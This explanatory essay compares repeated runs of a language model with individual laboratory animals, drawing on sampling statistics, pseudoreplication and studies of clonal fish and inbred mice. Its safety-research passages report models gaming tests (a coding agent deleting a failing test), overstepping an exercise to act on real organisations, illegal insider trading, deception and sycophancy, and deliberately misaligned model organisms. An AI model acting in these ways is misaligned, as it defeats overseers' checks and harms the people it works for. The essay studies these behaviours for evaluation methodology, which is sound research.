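# Run-to-run variation in language model outputs as a stand-in for individual differences

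## Repeated runs of one model and the comparison with laboratory animals

Run-to-run variation is the difference between a language model's outputs when it gets the same prompt more than once. To find out whether a model will deceive a user or sabotage code, AI safety researchers put it through the same situation dozens or hundreds of times and count how often it does so. This resembles an animal experiment in which a laboratory gives a drug to many mice because individual mice respond differently. AI researchers have also borrowed some of the biologists' vocabulary. These similarities could encourage people to treat a hundred runs as equivalent to a hundred animals.

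### Weights, tokens, prompts and runs

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. It starts from a text called the prompt, which may be a one-line question or many pages of instructions and documents, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. A run is one complete answer from one starting prompt. If the model is working as an agent, meaning it can issue commands to a computer, read the results and continue, the run includes all of those steps.

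The same weights and the same prompt give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding effects. The text can still differ between runs because the software usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Suppose someone asks a model whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the wallet back, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to opening with "No" and 0.1 to opening with "Yes". About one run in ten will open with "Yes", and because every later token depends on the text so far, the rest of that answer will tend to justify keeping the money. In an agent episode, runs of the same unchanged model can diverge further, because a different command returns a different result, which becomes part of the text the model continues from.

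How much the random draw of tokens can change a model's answers depends on its weights. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) put the wallet question and 174 others to a range of models, 20 times each. They picked questions on which unclear wording or a lack of preference would not easily excuse contradictory answers. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI took a single position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. When given the prompt "Who are you? Describe yourself.", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, but a version further trained on examples of code containing security holes gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities. The researchers left temperature and the other settings mostly at their defaults, so the random draw alone is unlikely to account for the difference between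 the two models.

### Model organisms and misbehaviour rates

The insecure-code version of GPT-4.1 is a model organism, which in AI safety means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023), in *Model organisms of misalignment*, argued for building such models, which they described as "in vitro demonstrations" of failures that might one day be catastrophic. At the time there was little strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that tricks the people training it. They thought one reason was that such a failure requires several tendencies and abilities acting together. In the laboratory, researchers can produce these ingredients separately, look for their causes, and test remedies on a model they know to be faulty. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*,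 Evan Hubinger compared the work to mouse studies, in which scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed model organisms. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety technique. In natural organisms, a failure emerges from a plausible course of training. In constructed organisms, researchers train the behaviour in directly. Ward's example of a natural organism is a model that becomes broadly misaligned after training on one narrow task, as the insecure-code model did.

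The term "model organism" changed meaning when AI researchers borrowed it from biology. *On model organisms* points out that biologists typically use it to mean a species, such as the laboratory mouse *Mus musculus*. A species has many individuals, and an experimenter can order fifty of them. In AI, a model organism is one set of weights, and every copy is identical. It is therefore unclear what corresponds to a single mouse. One candidate is a run of the model. Another is a version trained separately with the same recipe but a different training seed (the number that sets the random choices in training).

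In practice researchers count runs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows the usual form of the scoring. The experimenters fix a set of prompts and a rule *M* that assigns each output *y* a 1 if it is misaligned and a 0 if it is not. For one of their organisms, the training data contained only cases in which a user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it; the misbehaviour they then looked for was confirming an answer that was wrong. The average of the scores over *n* runs is the misbehaviour rate:

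$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(y_i)$$

Researchers need a rate because a single run yields only a 0 or a 1. If a model misbehaves with probability 0.2 on each run, independently of the others, a single run will show no misbehavior four times in five. Five runs will all show none about a third of the time, and twenty runs about once in ninety attempts.

Commercial models also have misbehaviour rates. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several of them a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). AISI's *Incident Report* gives a lower rate, with unsanctioned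 action in 10 of 122 runs (8%), because it pools the runs of all the models.

### What differences between animals do in an experiment

Animals of one strain, kept in identical cages and fed identical food, still respond differently to the same drug. Much of the standard theory of experiments relies on these differences, although experimenters often regard them as a nuisance. Experimenters judge a treatment effect by comparing it with the differences between animals, and they use random allocation to spread those differences evenly over the groups. The differences also allow them to generalise a result to animals that nobody tested.

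*What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* (Karp and Fry, 2021) works through a study that shows all three. Researchers want to know whether a compound causes liver cells to die. They randomly divide male Wistar rats (a common laboratory strain) into two groups, give one group the compound and the other an inactive liquid, and count the dying cells in a slice of each rat's liver. This is the simplest design, and it treats any difference among rats given the same treatment as experimental error.

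That error is the yardstick. Suppose the treated rats average 26 dying cells and the untreated ones 20. Whether a gap of 6 means anything depends on how far rats in the same group differ from each other. If *s* is the typical spread within a group (the standard deviation), and the groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ rats, the uncertainty of the gap, or standard error, is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

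With eight rats in each group, this comes to half of *s*. If rats in a group typically differ by 2 cells, the standard error is 1 and the gap is six times as large, far more than chance would plausibly produce. If they typically differ by 15, the standard error is 7.5, which is larger than the gap, and the experiment has shown very little. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, defines replication as the number of independent observations needed to estimate the variation that the treatment does not explain. Comparing one treated rat with one untreated rat would also give a gap, but there would be no way to tell whether it was large relative to that variation.

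Random allocation deals with a separate problem, which is that rats already differ when they arrive at an experiment. Some are heavier, some are more easily stressed, and some perhaps carry a mild infection. If the technician put the first eight rats out of the crate into the treated group, and the slow, sickly ones were the easiest to catch, the effects of sickness would be mistaken for effects of the drug. Random allocation gives every rat the same chance of being in either group, so on average the groups match in weight, health and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Karp and Fry cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which studies without randomization had 3.4 times the odds of finding a treatment effect. Randomization can balance the differences between rats because they exist before the treatment and stay with the animal through the experiment.

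The remaining job is to generalize to animals outside the laboratory. The sixteen rats in the liver study stand for a population. Karp and Fry use the term "inference space" for the population that the animals came from and that the result applies to. In their example, it includes only male Wistar rats in one highly standardized environment. Voelkl and Würbel (2021) write in *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* that a result should reproduce if the animals are true random samples of the target population, but that such a sample is practically impossible to get for a whole species. They add that inbred animals under uniform conditions show only a small part of the possible responses. They think this is an overlooked reason why repeat studies so often fail. In one review they cite, the drug company Bayer could fully reproduce only 14 of 67 published findings.

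When a laboratory buys more uniform animals, the animals within each group vary less, so it needs fewer of them to detect an effect. However, any effect it finds has been shown for a narrower range of animals.

### The argument for treating runs as animals

The case for carrying these methods over to language models has four steps:

1. Runs of one model under the same conditions differ.
2. The differences last long enough to mark one unit off from another.
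3. The runs are a sample of the population that the claim is about.
4. So researchers can treat runs as an animal study treats animals.

The opening premise is the easiest to check, since it takes only a second run under the same conditions. "The same conditions" must mean the same weights, prompt and sampling settings and, for an agent, the same state of the computer it acts on.

The second, less obvious premise is that individuals differ in lasting ways, which researchers take for granted with mice. A mouse that is bolder than its cage-mates on Monday will probably still be bolder on Friday. In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin (2022) recounts that even genetically identical mice differ widely under highly standardized conditions. Biologists use a measure called repeatability for how much of the variation in a trait comes from lasting differences between individuals. For a run to resemble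 a mouse in this respect, something about run 17 would have to set it apart from run 18 and persist long enough for a researcher to measure the run again or assign it to a group.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what the researcher wants to claim. "This model misbehaves in this scenario" is a claim about runs of one model, while "models trained in this way misbehave" is a claim about a population of models. A set of runs might be a fair sample for the first claim without being a sample of the population in the second.

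The conclusion covers all three purposes that animals serve, but it could hold for some and fail for others. For example, a researcher might be justified in using the spread among runs as a standard of comparison but not in extending the result to any other model.

### Twenty runs in a hundred

Suppose a laboratory puts one model organism, working as a coding agent, in a scenario where it can make the tests pass without doing the task. The laboratory runs the scenario 100 times from the same prompt, and the model cheats in 20 runs. Does the 100 count individuals, or repeated trials of one individual?

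Biologists also have to decide what counts as a separate individual in their experiments, and they often get it wrong. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. The researcher could get ten numbers by weighing the brains of five males and five females, or by weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each. In the second case, a statistical test on the ten numbers is meaningless, because the experiment contains only one animal of each sex. Treating repeated measurements as if they were separate animals is called pseudoreplication. Lazic and colleagues found it in 46% of a random sample of 200 published studies in which researchers treated a parent and measured its offspring. Only 22% had clearly used the correct sample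 size, and the remaining 32% gave too little information to tell.

Their remedy is to distinguish the entity the claim is about, the entity the experimenter randomly assigns to a treatment, and the entity that is measured. The sample size, *N*, is the number of entities assigned. In the liver study, each rat fills all three roles, so there is little doubt about what to count. Doubt arises when different entities fill these roles. Reynolds describes six mice, three per treatment, with three samples taken from each. This gives 18 measurements, but *N* is 6 because the experimenter assigned six mice. If four mice in one cage all receive drug A and four in another all receive drug B, the experimenter assigned cages, so *N* is 2.

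If the hundred runs are 100 independent units, the standard error of the 20% cheating rate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100}$, or 4 percentage points, and a rival model that cheated in 40 of 100 runs would be clearly different. If they are 100 measurements of one unit, the same 4 points show how precisely the laboratory has measured that unit, but not how much another unit would differ. Graham and colleagues raise a further objection, that a rate of misaligned responses cannot distinguish a model that stably holds a bad goal from one that switches between incompatible personas from run to run.

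Papers on animals can state in one line what was counted. *Reporting animal research*, the handbook to a set of guidelines for publishing animal studies, reprints such a line from a study of brain slices. The study defines *n* as the number of animals, then lists the number of recordings from each slice and the number of slices from each animal. An equivalent line for the coding agent would have to list 100 runs, one model and one scenario separately.

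## Individual differences among genetically identical animals

Genetically identical animals are the closest biological parallel to runs of a language model, which all use the same weights. Biologists have found since at least 1920 that such animals still differ from each other, so shared weights may not rule out individual differences between runs. Recent studies have followed some of these differences in animals for months, and their results help distinguish what makes a difference individual from what only tends to accompany individual differences.

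### Repeatability

Biologists who study behaviour do not expect an individual to act the same way every time. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, use "behavioural individuality" to mean that animals differ from each other on average, even though each one varies from test to test.

To measure this, researchers test each animal several times. They then split the total variance, $V_T$, into variance among individuals, $V_I$, and variance within individuals. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Repeatability, *R*, is the share of the total that lies among individuals:

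$$R = \frac{V_I}{V_T}, \qquad V_I = V_G + V_{PE}, \qquad V_T = V_I + V_{TE} + V_e$$

$V_G$ comes from genetic differences between the animals. $V_{PE}$ comes from non-genetic influences with lasting effects, such as a poor diet early in life. Biologists call these "permanent environmental effects", although they only have to last as long as the testing does. If a researcher tests a mouse with a mild infection three times in one afternoon, the infection's effect counts towards $V_{PE}$. If the tests are a month apart, it counts towards $V_{TE}$, the variance from temporary conditions. $V_e$ comes from measurement error, for example when a tracking camera measures distances inaccurately.

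Suppose a researcher takes three mice from each of two colonies, tests each mouse three times, and records how many metres it walks in five minutes.

| Mouse | First colony | Average | Second colony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 8, 15, 22 | 15 |
| 2 | 13, 15, 17 | 15 | 10, 17, 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 12, 13, 20 | 15 |

In the first colony, the variance within each mouse is 4, and the variance of the three mice's averages is 25. An average of three tests still contains a third of the within-mouse variance, about 1.3, so the researcher subtracts that and estimates $V_I$ at 23.7. Repeatability is 23.7 / (23.7 + 4), or 0.86. In the second colony, all three averages are 15, so the estimates of $V_I$ and repeatability are both zero.

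Both colonies produced the same nine distances, so the spread is the same in each. Without knowing which mouse walked which distance, no one could tell that one colony has lasting individual differences and the other shows no sign of any. Testing nine mice once each would not distinguish these two cases either.

Real behaviour falls between these extremes. Sweep and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average repeatability of 0.37. In a typical behavioural test, then, differences between animals account for less of the variation than changes within the same animal and measurement error combined.

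### Gärtner's third component

In what Sweep and colleagues call the standard model, individuality is the sum of genetic effects and lasting environmental effects. This model can be tested with animals that share all their genes and grow up in the same conditions. Among these animals, $V_G$, $V_{PE}$ and repeatability should all be close to zero.

Some of the earliest evidence that animals differ for reasons other than genes and shared environment came from guinea pigs. Davey Smith (2011), in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’*, describes a 1920 paper in which the geneticist Sewall Wright tried to account for differences in their piebald coat patterns. Wright found that conditions littermates share, such as food, weather and their mother's health, mattered little. He attributed most of the non-genetic variance to "irregularities in development" that had the sort of causes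 people call chance. These irregularities were even more dominant in an inbred strain, whose members differed little genetically. At first Wright could not separate them from errors in grading the coats, but he and a student, Herman Chase, later graded the coats independently and showed that such errors contributed little.

Klaus Gärtner studied differences among genetically identical animals for more than 20 years, mostly in laboratory rats and mice. *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28* (Whitelaw, Chong and colleagues, 2010) summarises his results. Gärtner used inbred strains to reduce genetic variation and standardised care to reduce environmental variation, but the range of traits such as body weight did not shrink significantly. Moving animals into the wild, where conditions vary far more, did not widen it. He estimated that the environment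 after birth accounted for 20 to 30% of the range of body weight in inbred mice. The other 70 to 80% had no known origin, and he called it the "third component", beside genes and environment.

Different conditions before birth might have explained the variation. According to *What makes each of us unique?* (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024), Gärtner made identical twins by splitting embryos at the eight-cell stage and put each half into a different surrogate mother. Genes and shared environment again left 70 to 80% of the variance in body weight unexplained. Plomin describes a further comparison, in mice, between twins that developed in the same womb and twins that developed in different wombs. Twin pairs were equally similar in both groups, so differences between wombs probably had little systematic effect.

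*The presence of bifurcations as a 'third component of individual differences'* (2012), a commentary on Gärtner's paper, argues that some leftover variation should be expected because complete experimental control is impossible. The size of that variation is more interesting, as are Gärtner's attempts to change it by altering the animals' genes and surroundings. If small lapses in standardization caused the variation, the much larger differences among animals living in the wild should have had a visible effect.

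Gärtner's percentage is the share of variation that known causes did not explain, and it could include temporary effects and measurement error as well as lasting differences. It is therefore not a repeatability and cannot be compared directly with the average of 0.37 for behaviour. To find out whether unexplained differences in behaviour last, researchers have to test the same animals again.

### Clonal fish

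The Amazon molly, *Poecilia formosa*, is well suited to such tests. This all-female freshwater fish normally produces genetic copies of itself, and its young need no parental care, so researchers can separate them at birth. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, took newborn mollies from mothers who were sisters from one brood. They put some into separate compartments on the day of birth and let others live with siblings for 7 or 28 days first. At seven weeks they tested each fish four times, on alternate days, and recorded how far it swam in five minutes in an open tank.

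The standard model predicted a repeatability close to zero for the fish that had always lived apart, but the observed value was about 0.3. Time spent with siblings made no detectable difference, although each of the three groups contained only 31 or 32 fish.

Sweep and colleagues point out that a ratio of this kind can mislead. Uniform conditions may reduce the temporary variation in the denominator, which would raise repeatability even if the fish differed very little. Bierbach and colleagues partly answer this by observing that the absolute variation among their clones was close to what they had seen in a related, non-clonal species measured in a similar way. They did not test the two species side by side.

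In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) studied when behavioural differences between clones appear. They moved 26 newborn clones into identical tanks and photographed each one every three seconds during daylight for 70 days. On the first day, the repeatability of hourly swimming speed was already 0.65, but this could partly reflect fish that were unwell or unsettled all day. Behaviour in the first week also predicted behaviour in the tenth, which is better evidence of lasting individuality. The differences widened with age, and neither the fish's size nor its mother explained them.

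Laskowski and colleagues think the early start points to causes before birth, such as chance events in the embryo or small differences in what the mother supplied. They acknowledge that the fish may also have had different experiences in the hours between birth and transfer to the tanks.

Chance differences can affect how many offspring an animal leaves. In *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023) followed 34 mollies for 280 days and counted 2,522 offspring in 152 broods. Some fish consistently had larger young (repeatability 0.40) or larger broods (0.18) than others. Early activity did not predict reproduction, but fish that spent more time feeding in their first four weeks grew larger, and larger fish had larger offspring.

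### Inbred mice in one enclosure

Mice provide similar evidence in a mammal, though with less control over what each animal experienced. Freund and colleagues put 40 female inbred mice into one large enclosure for three months (*Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, 2013, reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*). Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers used these records to calculate "roaming entropy", which is high when a mouse spreads its time evenly over the enclosure and low when it keeps to a few places.

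They divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's roaming entropy. The variance of these totals grew by a factor of 22. Much of that growth comes from adding up the periods, because a total over four periods would have 16 times the variance of the first period even if every mouse kept to its original level of roaming. Stronger evidence that new differences emerged is that a mouse's roaming at the start did not significantly predict how fast its total rose later. In the mollies, by contrast, behaviour in the first week predicted behaviour in the tenth.

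Mice that had roamed more widely by the end of the study had also grown more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons, but the study cannot establish which caused the other.

Bierbach and colleagues object that the mice in such studies lived in groups. Mice form hierarchies, and a mouse that others drive away from part of the enclosure has a different environment from its rivals. Freund and colleagues acknowledge that inbreeding is never perfect and mention an estimate of 8 to 12 single-letter DNA differences across the genome. They suggest that small initial differences of several kinds could give mice different experiences, which would then increase the differences in their brains and behaviour.

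### How chance in development becomes a lasting trait

The clearest account of a mechanism comes from fruit flies. Leao and colleagues describe research on a group of neurons in the fly's visual system, each of which grows towards one of two brain regions. The choice of region is partly random, so the wiring differs between flies and between the left and right sides of the same brain. The more asymmetrical a fly's wiring was, the more this affected how it oriented itself towards an object, and each fly's performance stayed stable over time. When the researchers bred from flies with extreme behaviour, the offspring showed the full range found in the population, so the parents had not passed on their individual behaviour.

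Work on mice suggests that genes can affect how much chance influences development. Whitelaw and colleagues studied inbred mice with a reduced supply of one of two proteins that help keep genes switched off. They compared these mice with normal littermates raised by the same mother in the same cage. Mice with less of either protein varied more in body weight. Among adult females, the standard deviation of weight was 22% of the average in mice with less of the protein Trim28 and 15% in their normal sisters. Some of the affected females became obese and others did not, although they had the same mutation and upbringing. Reducing several other proteins with related functions did not increase variation in weight, so the finding does not apply to every disturbance of gene regulation.

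### Inbred and outbred crickets

The fish studies had no genetically varied group to compare with the clones. Sweep and colleagues made this kind of comparison in October 2026 with banded crickets, *Gryllodes sigillatus*. They used five inbred lines, created by 23 generations of brother-sister mating, and one outbred line descended from crickets caught in California. Crickets within an inbred line were almost genetically identical. All the lines lived in the same room on the same diet.

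The researchers put each cricket into an open arena up to three times and measured how far it walked in 220 seconds. The analysis covered 611 trials with 238 crickets. The variances in the table are in units of 10,000 square centimetres.

| | Outbred crickets | Inbred crickets |
|---|---|---|
| Variance among individuals | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| Variance within individuals | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Repeatability | 0.41 | 0.15 |
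| 95% credible interval for repeatability | 0.22 to 0.59 | 0 to 0.27 |

Variance among individuals was roughly three times as large in the outbred crickets, as the standard model predicts. The inbred crickets also varied more from one trial to the next, which lowered their repeatability further. The researchers had not predicted this and could not readily explain it. This extra variation accounts for only a small part of the difference in repeatability. If the inbred crickets had varied as little between trials as the outbred ones, their repeatability would still have been only about 0.19.

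Because the credible interval for the inbred crickets extends to zero, they may have had no lasting individual differences. When the inbred lines are considered separately, variance among individuals was close to zero in three of them and about half that of the outbred line in the other two. Sweep and colleagues consider accidental crossbreeding the most conservative explanation. Alternatively, some genotypes may produce more variable animals than others. Small environmental differences could also be responsible, since the researchers tested the lines at different times of year. One of the two variable lines was the only one they tested in winter, when the air in the building was driest. However, they tested the other at the same time as a line that showed almost no individuality.

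The paper lists three main caveats. The researchers had collected the data for other purposes, so they describe the analysis as exploratory. The inbred and outbred lines came from different founding populations, which probably began with different amounts of genetic variation. There were only 50 outbred crickets, compared with 188 inbred ones, although the researchers argue that this would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

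Sweep and colleagues conclude that genes and known environmental influences may sometimes be enough to explain individuality, but are not necessary for it in every species. They suggest that clonal species may be unusual. A molly cannot rely on genetic variation to make her young differ, so evolution may have favoured another way of producing variety as insurance against a changing environment. This would not explain the results from inbred mice and flies, which normally reproduce sexually. Sweep and colleagues acknowledge that biologists are finding variation among genetically identical animals in more and more species.

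### What makes a difference individual

Genes are probably one source of individuality, since crickets without genetic variation had about a third as much of it. But a difference can be individual without having a genetic cause. The fly with lopsided wiring differs from other flies as an individual, and so does a molly that swims faster than her genetically identical sisters from her first week to her tenth.

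These count as individual differences because they last. A researcher can measure them again in the same animal, as in the first of the two mouse colonies, where one animal walked furthest in every test. Something particular to each animal must preserve the difference from one test to the next. In the flies it is the wiring of the brain. In other cases, such as the mollies, biologists have not identified it, but a chance event early in development can leave a permanent trace in an individual fish's body.

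By this standard, runs of a language model could show individual differences despite having identical weights, just as genetically identical fish can. However, the fish acquired their differences during development, which corresponds more closely to a model's training than to a run.

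## Variation from sampling: temperature and nucleus sampling

Most of the differences between runs of a language model arise while the software produces the text, because it draws each token at random, whereas the clonal mollies probably acquired many of their differences before birth. The temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn, and the nucleus sampling setting removes the least likely ones.

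### From scores to a token

At each step, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, and a higher one means a likelier token. The software turns logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. With logits $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j / T)}$$

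The exponential function makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the middle row of the table. (The other rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

| Temperature | A | B | C |
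|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. A is about 7 times as likely as C at temperature 1, 55 times at 0.5 and under 3 times at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1. Software cannot divide by zero, so at "temperature 0" it takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

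To draw a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects A, a number from 0.67 up to 0.91 selects B, and anything higher selects C. The same number can select different tokens at different temperatures. For example, 0.95 selects C at temperature 1 but B at 0.5.

### Nucleus sampling

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue thousands of passages. The text got stuck in loops when they searched for the most probable continuation, and it became incoherent when they sampled from the full set of probabilities. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, that together came up too often.

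Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability at each step and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, *p*. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The set, called the nucleus, changes size from step to step. Holtzman and colleagues found that it usually contained between one and a thousand tokens.

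In the three-token example at temperature 1, with *p* = 0.9, A and B together have a probability of 0.91, so the nucleus contains only those two tokens and C can never appear. Dividing their probabilities by 0.91 gives 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains that the result can depend on whether the software applies temperature or truncation first. For example, at temperature 2 and *p* = 0.9, applying temperature first gives A and B a combined probability of only 0.81, so C stays in the nucleus with a probability of 0.19. Truncating first removes C before temperature takes effect, leaving A at 0.62 and B at 0.38. Two laboratories could therefore report identical settings even though only one of them could ever sample C. llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, truncates first by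 default. On ordinary test questions, La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, but one rare token would barely change an average over test questions.

### Behaviour that truncation hides

Suppose C is the first token of a command that deletes a failing test, and the model cannot cheat in any other way. Without truncation, the model cheats in 9% of runs. With *p* = 0.9, it never cheats, however many times the laboratory runs it. A thousand clean runs would normally be good evidence that the misbehaviour rate is below about 0.3%, but here they would be good evidence only about the model combined with this sampler, not about the same weights with a different one.

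A token with a probability above 1 − *p* is always kept, because the tokens ranked above it cannot add up to *p* without it. With *p* = 0.95, any token with a probability above 5% is kept, and a rarer one is kept only if the tokens ranked above it add up to less than 0.95. This is awkward for safety testing, where researchers may be looking for a failure that occurs in one run in a thousand. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) proved a related point about text quality in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur in the language, but it necessarily discards some other tokens that could occur too.

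In a real model, truncation blocks particular tokens at particular steps, but the model may still reach the same behaviour another way. An agent that cannot begin with the deletion command might write a harmless sentence first and delete the test later. Truncation can also raise a misbehaviour rate. If B were the token that led to cheating, the rate would rise from 24% to 27%, because B would gain part of C's probability.

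Researchers can avoid the problem by turning truncation off. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a study of models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, samples at temperature 1 with *p* = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### How one token redirects a run

Because each token drawn affects every later probability, the probability of a whole answer is a product in which each factor depends on all the tokens before it:

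$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drawing tokens one after another in this way samples whole texts exactly from the model's distribution. At temperature 1 and without truncation, the share of runs that misbehave therefore estimates the total probability the model gives to misbehaving texts, but other settings change the distribution being sampled, so the share no longer estimates that probability.

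Small chances of drawing a less likely token add up quickly over an answer. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, only about 13% of 200-token answers would use the most likely token throughout. Real models are often much less certain. In *LLMbench*, Berry (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about an essay by Italo Calvino and looked at the 26th token of the answer. Five candidates had probabilities between 12% and 15%. The software drew "concerning", although "the", "through" and "in" were all slightly more likely. "Through" would have led to roughly the same meaning, but "the" would have required a different kind of sentence. When Berry ran the prompt five times, pairs of answers shared 42% of their words on average.

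Many of these forks change only the wording, but some change the outcome. *Control the Temperature* (2025) looked for the latter in mathematics problems, using solutions that were correct under greedy decoding and examining the places where the model writes a number. At some of these places, drawing any token other than the most likely one tended to make the final answer wrong. The risk was higher where the model's probabilities were more spread out.

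The first word of a command might determine how the rest of an agent's run goes. In one run, the agent opens the file with the bug, and in another it opens the file with the tests. After that, cheating may be very likely in one run and very unlikely in the other.

### Measured effects on behaviour

Changing the temperature can have a large effect on a model's misbehaviour rate or none. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put seven models in a scenario where an agent working for a company can trade illegally on inside information. They ran each model 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, without truncation.

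| Model | Share of runs with illegal trading |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, rising to 53.3% at 0.6, then lower |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, rising to about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76%, declining slightly as temperature rose |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About zero at every temperature |

They do not give figures for the seventh model, Llama 3.3. When Libert and colleagues repeated sets of 300 runs at one temperature, the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance cannot account for DeepSeek's rise of 48 points. (The rates at temperature 0 are not simply 0% or 100% because rounding can change a model's answers even there.)

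The three-token example suggests how temperature could have such different effects. If misbehaviour begins with B, the second-likeliest token, it never happens under greedy decoding but happens in 12% of runs at temperature 0.5 and 24% at temperature 1. If it begins with A, the likeliest, it always happens under greedy decoding and becomes rarer as the temperature rises. If it begins with a token whose logit is far below the rest, its rate stays near zero at all three settings.

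The GPT-5 results may have been flat because the model ran at only one temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.1 because the model supports only the default of 1. If the same restriction applied in the trading experiment, all eleven GPT-5 results came from the default temperature.

Two other studies found that temperature had little effect. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user holds a false belief and keeps pressing a model to agree with it. By the 25th turn, DeepSeek V4 Pro had asserted the falsehood as its own view in 91% to 93% of conversations at each of the four temperatures tested. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that deception scores for OpenAI models stayed largely the same between temperatures 0 and 1. The study then used temperature 1 throughout, partly because some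 of the models supported no other setting.

An average can also stay about the same while individual answers become less predictable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models with publicly downloadable weights. Each model answered every request with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled the answers as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label differed between seeds for 5% of requests at temperature 0 and 24% at temperature 1. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 12% to 18%. Yet full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone, which would lower the rate without making the model safer.

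La Rosa measured this kind of breakdown directly in 13 open-weight models. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The loss came from more runs hitting the length limit or ending without an answer, not from more wrong answers. Truncating the sampling distribution prevented most of the damage, but at temperatures 0.7 and 1 it did not improve the models that had remained accurate. A researcher who raises the temperature to see a wider range of behaviour may therefore get more nonsense, which a scoring rule will record as good behaviour if it gives nonsense a 0.

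### Services that fix the settings

These experiments require changing the sampling settings, which some leading companies no longer allow. In 2025 Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they could set temperature or top-p but not both. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), and some values return an error.

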